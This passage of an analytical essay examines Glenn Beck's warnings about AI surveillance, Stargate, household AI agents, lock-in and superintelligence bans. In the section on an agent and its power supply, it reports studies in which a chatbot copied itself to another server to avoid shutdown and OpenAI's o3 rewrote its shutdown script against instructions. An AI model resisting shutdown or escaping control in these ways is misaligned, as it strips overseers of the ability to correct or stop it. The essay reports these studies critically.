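Even if the challengers won, much of Ellison's plan would be unaffected. These cases concern when police may look through a stored record of someone's movements, but his alarm would go off during a live event in front of an officer, and courts have generally let officers watch what happens in front of them. Police can also buy data from private companies. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), Jason Koebler of 404 Media says that surveillance contractors do things the government itself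 would need a warrant to do. *Chatrie* narrowed that gap by protecting data held by Google, but the police in that case had demanded the data, not bought it.

### Police AI in 2026 and Stargate's part in it

AI review of body camera footage was still rare when Ellison spoke. NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024) reported that 30 of the roughly 18,000 U.S. police agencies were using Truleo. Other companies, including Axon and Polis Solutions, now sell similar tools, but a national count for 2026 is hard to find. Police unions in Seattle and in Vallejo, California, have fought the technology. Axon is best placed to spread it. R Street's *Unlocking the full potential of body cameras with artificial intelligence* says the company has a near-monopoly on body cameras and that its newest model connects to the internet, which live monitoring would require.

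License plate cameras have caused more public controversy. Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, says that people across "the entire political spectrum" hate Flock's cameras. By late 2026, police could already buy most of the parts of Ellison's system, though usually as separate products from companies other than Oracle. In the remarks 404 Media transcribed, Ellison named no department that used Oracle's camera.

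None of these tools needed Stargate, whose data centers are for OpenAI's models. Aurora had tried Truleo and dropped it before Stargate existed. The 483,000 hours of video that Phoenix uploaded in 2020 equal an average of about 55 cameras recording at once. If the cameras never switched off, they would produce several times as much video, but processing it would still be a small job for a campus like Abilene. Monitoring every street and doorbell camera in the country would take far more computing.

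Beck could answer that a data center that runs a chatbot one day can analyze video the next. Oracle, which owns the chips in Abilene, also wants to sell cameras to the police. The Intercept reports that immigration agents already use software from the data company Palantir to find people, and that the military has used Anthropic's Claude, a general-purpose model, in bombing Iran. This makes police use of OpenAI's models quite plausible, but it is not evidence that anyone built Stargate for that purpose, and Beck cites no plan or contract that suggests it.

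*The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* (Seacrest and Snider, 2025), a study for the free-market R Street Institute, argues that the line between security and surveillance lies in "the policies that govern" the technology. If this is right, people who want to stop a system like Ellison's should probably pay more attention to police contracts and state laws than to data centers. Aurora, for example, ended its AI review just by not renewing a contract.

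In October 2026, another Blaze host, Daniel Horowitz, linked data centers to surveillance in Blaze Media's *Is the AI boom really about intelligence — or building a surveillance state?* He warns that AI will cement the surveillance state. Beck wants America to reach AGI first, but Horowitz considers AGI the least useful and most expensive kind of AI and prefers AI that does narrow tasks on small, local computers. Reading license plates is one such task, and police can do it without Stargate's data centers.

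## Whether dependence on AI could be undone

A city can drop a police contract, as Aurora did, but in the last part of his argument, Beck says people would be unable to give up surveillance that they had signed up for themselves. In the Stargate essay, he calls AI "the ultimate jailer" and expects AI agents to bring this about.

Beck is convincing about why people would let AI agents into their lives. He says much less about what would stop people from giving the agents up, and two guests on his shows gave better reasons than he did.

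### What agents offer and what they need

Beck wrote that by 2026 people would hear less about "AI" and more about "agents." Technology commentator Jeff Brown had described a household agent to him in early 2025, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Is This The Future of "AI Agents" in 2025?* The agent would learn what a family eats, order a week's groceries, charge them to a card or bank account, and schedule delivery for when someone was home. Beck told listeners that this would happen within the year.

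The vocabulary changed more slowly than Beck expected. In February 2026, in The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), he was still explaining the word "agent" for people who hadn't heard it, and his company's headlines still use "AI." He had also moved the date of his prediction. Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025) reports that he predicted agents would be standard technology by Christmas 2026.

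Agents can now do this kind of work, but it is hard to find figures on how many households use them or how well off those households are. Beck's claim that the poor will find them especially tempting is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one, since the rich can already pay people to run their errands. But a family with little in the bank has more to lose from a mistaken payment. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that giving these systems access to a bank account could have "catastrophic effects."

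Beck's argument about privacy is stronger. In February he said people would connect their agents to their email, calendar, bank, subscriptions, shopping, location and habits. Brown's grocery agent would need several of these to work, so a customer couldn't use it without sharing the data. All this data together would reveal far more about someone than a street camera could, without any government having to install anything.

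According to Blaze Media, Beck also sees a commercial danger. He recalled telling the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2011 that if someone used Google to plan a competitor to it, Google could work out the plan, finish it first and leave the inventor "a serf." An AI agent that reads a small company's email would let its developer see even more of the company's plans.

Beck expects people to accept all this because they want relief from small decisions, and he uses himself as an example. Fifteen years ago he was telling listeners never to let a company scan their faces, but he later started using Apple's Face ID because he was "super tired of all the passwords." The story shows how easily convenience can win over someone who has spent decades warning against it. He could still turn Face ID off today and go back to typing passwords, so the story doesn't show that he is trapped.

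### The agent that designed its own power supply

Beck also warns that AI may soon build its own power grid. He writes that "we've already seen tests" in which an agent, told to preserve itself, began designing systems to generate electricity without anyone asking it to. He names no laboratory, model or date, and several searches found no such test.

The closest match to Beck's story is roughly its reverse. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment by Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which researchers told a chatbot to advance renewable energy "at all cost." They gave it a company email saying it was about to be shut down because the company no longer shared that goal. The email also described how the chatbot might copy itself to another server, and the chatbot did so. In that test, survival was a means to the goal of clean energy. Somebody may have reversed the story before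 it reached Beck, but that is conjecture. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel Prize-winning AI researcher, told a London audience a similar story in July 2025 but left out the instructions, which made it sound as if the chatbot simply wanted to live.

At about the time the essay appeared, Beck described a better example in The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators*, an experiment by the safety firm Palisade Research on OpenAI's o3 model. The researchers gave o3 a series of math problems, with shutdown instructions after the third, and it rewrote the shutdown script to keep itself running. It did this even when they had explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns of AI’s ‘quiet detonation’* (2025). The experiment is evidence that an off switch can fail, but editing a script is very different from building a power plant, which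 takes land, turbines and, as at Stargate's site in Shackelford County, a state permit.

### The case for lock-in

In the same broadcast, Beck made a stronger argument about dependence than any in the essay. Eric Schmidt had said that if AI systems begin talking to each other in a language people can't understand, someone should unplug them. Beck agreed, but asked what would happen if the data center was the size of a city and was running defense systems, the stock market or factories. Switching off a country's factories would seriously harm it within days, whereas a family that gives up its agent only has to book its own hotels again. The longer the country had relied on AI, the fewer people would know how to do the work without it.

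Competition could lead to that point even if nobody wanted to reach it. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and advises Elon Musk's company xAI, discussed this with Beck in an interview that the Center dates to August 2024, a few weeks before Ellison's remark. The summary of The Glenn Beck Podcast's *Elon Musk Adviser* mentions an "unshakable totalitarian regime enabled by AI" and a "handoff" of control over society from humans to machines. According to the summary, Hendrycks also uses Darwinism to explain why natural selection favors AI over people. By the same logic, a company that waits for human approval would lose customers to one that doesn't, so each company would hand over a little more control than it would like.

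Beck has added to this pressure himself. He told Brown he had just warned radio executives and a convention of Christian broadcasters that they would be "left in the dust" within 36 months if they didn't start exploring AI. He also said AI must remain a tool and never become the boss. That rule is hard to follow for people who have been told to adopt AI or lose their careers.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, appeared on Beck's radio show in April 2025. He had quit because he thought the company was building AI without knowing how to control it. In *Former OpenAI Researcher WARNS of “Reckless Race” for AI Control*, he says OpenAI had promised up to 20 percent of its computing power to a team working on that problem and, as far as he knew, had never come close to providing it. Beck asked who would end up in control of superintelligent AI. "Well, probably no one," Kokotajlo said,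 or, failing that, "some CEO or president."

He explained this more fully to the podcast interviewer Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything, and whoever controls them "does not need humans."

This argument for lock-in is the hardest to answer. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, who can refuse orders, and workers, who can strike. A ruler with AI that did all those jobs could ignore refusals and strikes. Ellison's cameras would also be more dangerous in such a country, because no human officer would have to agree to act on an alarm. But Kokotajlo assumes that very few people control AI that can replace nearly everyone. Beck's argument starts roughly with a family letting an AI agent order its groceries, which does not create those conditions.

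If Kokotajlo is right that nobody will be in control, Beck's question about who is building AI, and why, also matters less, because an owner's good intentions don't make a system safer if the owner can't control it.

### Ways out

For now, customers have a choice of companies. Brown told Beck that xAI had been far behind its rivals a year earlier. It then turned an old factory near Memphis into a data center with 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, doubled the number of chips in another 92, and released a model that he considered the best on the market. A company can evidently lose its lead in AI quickly. But hardly anyone can afford 200,000 chips, and Beck is only partly reassured by competition among those who can. He told Kokotajlo that he liked Musk's company better than the others but didn't trust Musk either, and that he "certainly" didn't trust the government.

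Having a choice of AI agents also helps less if switching is difficult. An agent that has spent years learning a family's habits would be harder to replace than a search engine, unless the family could take its records to a competitor. Congress could require AI companies to allow this, much as American phone companies must let departing customers keep their numbers.

People can also download a model and run it themselves, so no AI company can see what they do with it or cut them off. Mitchell said that nonprofits were releasing more and more open models, though these were less capable than ChatGPT. The largest open models need more powerful hardware than most families own, and an agent running at home would still have to deal with the bank and the supermarket. Many of the leading downloadable models also come from Chinese developers, which is another difficulty for Beck.

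Governments have stopped profitable technologies before. In *Is Silicon Valley creating our cyborg replacements?!*, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark gave Beck the example of human cloning, which could have made people a great deal of money but became so stigmatized that it didn't happen. Beck recalled that a man in China had done it anyway, and Tegmark replied that the Chinese government had sent him to jail. (That scientist, He Jiankui, had edited the genes of embryos and hadn't cloned anyone, but China did imprison him.)

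Beck's jailer metaphor also doesn't distinguish between needing a technology and having no control over its supplier. Americans can't realistically give up electricity, but through regulators and elections they can change who supplies it, what it costs and what the supplier may do. They could treat AI the same way. Kokotajlo's argument suggests they could lose this control, because courts and elections restrain a government only while it needs people to cooperate. If he is right, Americans would need to write the rules before AI can replace those people.

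### The parallel movement and the race with China

In his essay, Beck offers little hope of writing any rules. He says of Stargate, "You can't stop it," and proposes "a parallel movement rooted in human dignity, decentralization, and liberty." He says the movement is growing but names no organization, leader or member, and he asks readers only to choose a side.

In the June 2025 monologue, Beck said that AI would be safe in the right hands if the people in charge were open about its programming and careful about its sources. He has since built Glenn AI, which draws on everything he has said over thirty years. This gives him control over its material, but most families have no comparable archive to use.

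A movement for decentralization could do more ordinary things, such as helping people run their own models, pressing for the right to move an agent's records, and defending cash, paper forms and bank branches with human staff. Defending these alternatives may matter most, because people can refuse an agent only if they can still get things done without one.

But in the same monologue, Beck worried that nobody would be able to tell people from bots online, and concluded, "To stop 1984, we may have to build 1984." He meant that people would have to prove they were human. Barack Obama's plan for online identity credentials, which Beck attacked in 2012, could have served that purpose.

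Beck's position on China is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of his argument. "If anyone must master AGI, it better be us," he writes. A movement parallel to Stargate wouldn't slow the race with China, so the two aims can coexist. But if America wins because a few companies built enormous data centers, winning will also bring the concentration of power he fears.

Tegmark described two AI races to Beck. In one, America and China compete for economic and military dominance using AI that people can control. The other, which he called a "suicide race," is to build superintelligence that nobody can control. Tegmark expected China's rulers to stay out of the second race because they like being in charge. The distinction gives Beck a way to reconcile some of his views, because he can support the first race and oppose the second.

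Beck doubts there is much distance between artificial general intelligence (AGI) and artificial superintelligence (ASI). In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said that once "you hit AGI, the road to ASI could be overnight," according to Blaze Media's *The countdown to artificial superintelligence begins* (2025). If so, America can't race to AGI and then decide whether to go further. It would need a working ban on ASI already in place, and a way to know that China had one too.

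### From surveillance to superintelligence

Beck has moved toward supporting such a ban. In October 2025 he signed the statement that he and Tegmark were discussing, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Other signatories included Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. Stargate's chairman had said the venture would eventually lead to superintelligence, so Beck was asking governments to stop part of what he had called unstoppable a few months earlier.

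A prohibition would need a law, and Beck may not like the people who write it. In June 2026, he attacked Bernie Sanders's plan for public shares in AI companies. By September, Sanders had introduced a bill aimed at superintelligence. In *Can this new Bernie Sanders bill stop 'superintelligence'?*, written for Beck's company, Chapados (2026) thought the bill might please critics of AI but could turn out to be "bloated leftism."

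In December 2025 Beck proposed a constitutional amendment against AI personhood. It would bar the states and the federal government from recognizing any AI as a person, however capable, or giving it civil rights or standing to sue or be sued. He expects AI companies to campaign for these rights because "if it has civil rights, no one can shut it down," and he thinks an AI with rights could also vote. The amendment would keep it legal to switch an AI off, which affects whether dependence could be undone. It would also stop a company from directing an injured customer to sue the AI instead of the company.

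It would not limit surveillance. The text expressly protects the use of AI in commerce, defense and "other lawful purposes," so the cameras Ellison described would be as legal as before. Corporations such as Oracle would keep their legal personhood. It also would not restrain a superintelligence that ignored the law. Beck seems uneasy about a permanent ban. On The Glenn Beck Program in early February 2026, he asked whether people who created something conscious "would become slave owners."

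That same month he gave his most careful account of the danger. AI agents had been posting about freedom and privacy on Moltbook, a message board meant only for them, and some people took this as a sign that they were becoming conscious. Beck told listeners that the agents were repeating language learned from humans. The present threat, he said, was "delegation without wisdom," in which people hand their judgment to systems they don't understand. This is close to the essay's argument about dependence, but it doesn't require a villain like the essay's Ellison or an AI that wants to survive.

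By May Beck was emphasizing the more dramatic dangers again. In an interview with Allie Beth Stuckey, described in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck* (2026), he began with surveillance, saying that today's technology would have been horrendous in Hitler's hands. He then compared superintelligence to a hostile alien and said no one could ever control it. These dangers call for different remedies, because limits on data collection and police powers would hinder a tyrant but wouldn't contain a superintelligence, and a ban on superintelligence would still leave a tyrant with all of today's tools.

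When Stuckey asked how to stop it, Beck passed on a prediction from a source high in the technology world that governments would eventually forbid superintelligence, and that countries such as Russia and China might kill developers who refused to stop. This scenario depends on authoritarian governments wanting to keep control of their own people.

In August 2026 Beck responded to Sam Altman's claim that humanity was now "in the singularity," a term people in AI use for a time when AI improves itself faster than humans can follow. According to Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck's URGENT warning* (2026), Beck explained it as the pull of a black hole and said, "You cannot reverse the engines." He had used the same image with Brown in early 2025, saying people were about to be sucked in and couldn't turn around. In between, he had signed a call to stop, which would have had little point if he had been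 right the first time.

His advice in August was more practical than his metaphor. He wanted to keep China from controlling AI and using it for surveillance, and he wanted American towns to bargain hard with companies that hoped to build data centers. He said a town could refuse outright, or refuse unless the company got rid of everyone's property tax or paid 20 percent of their electricity bills. This is the closest he has come to describing decentralization in practice, and it gives local people some power over a project like Stargate. But the terms he suggested are all financial. A town could also ask for a say in how the local police use AI, which would address his original concern about surveillance.
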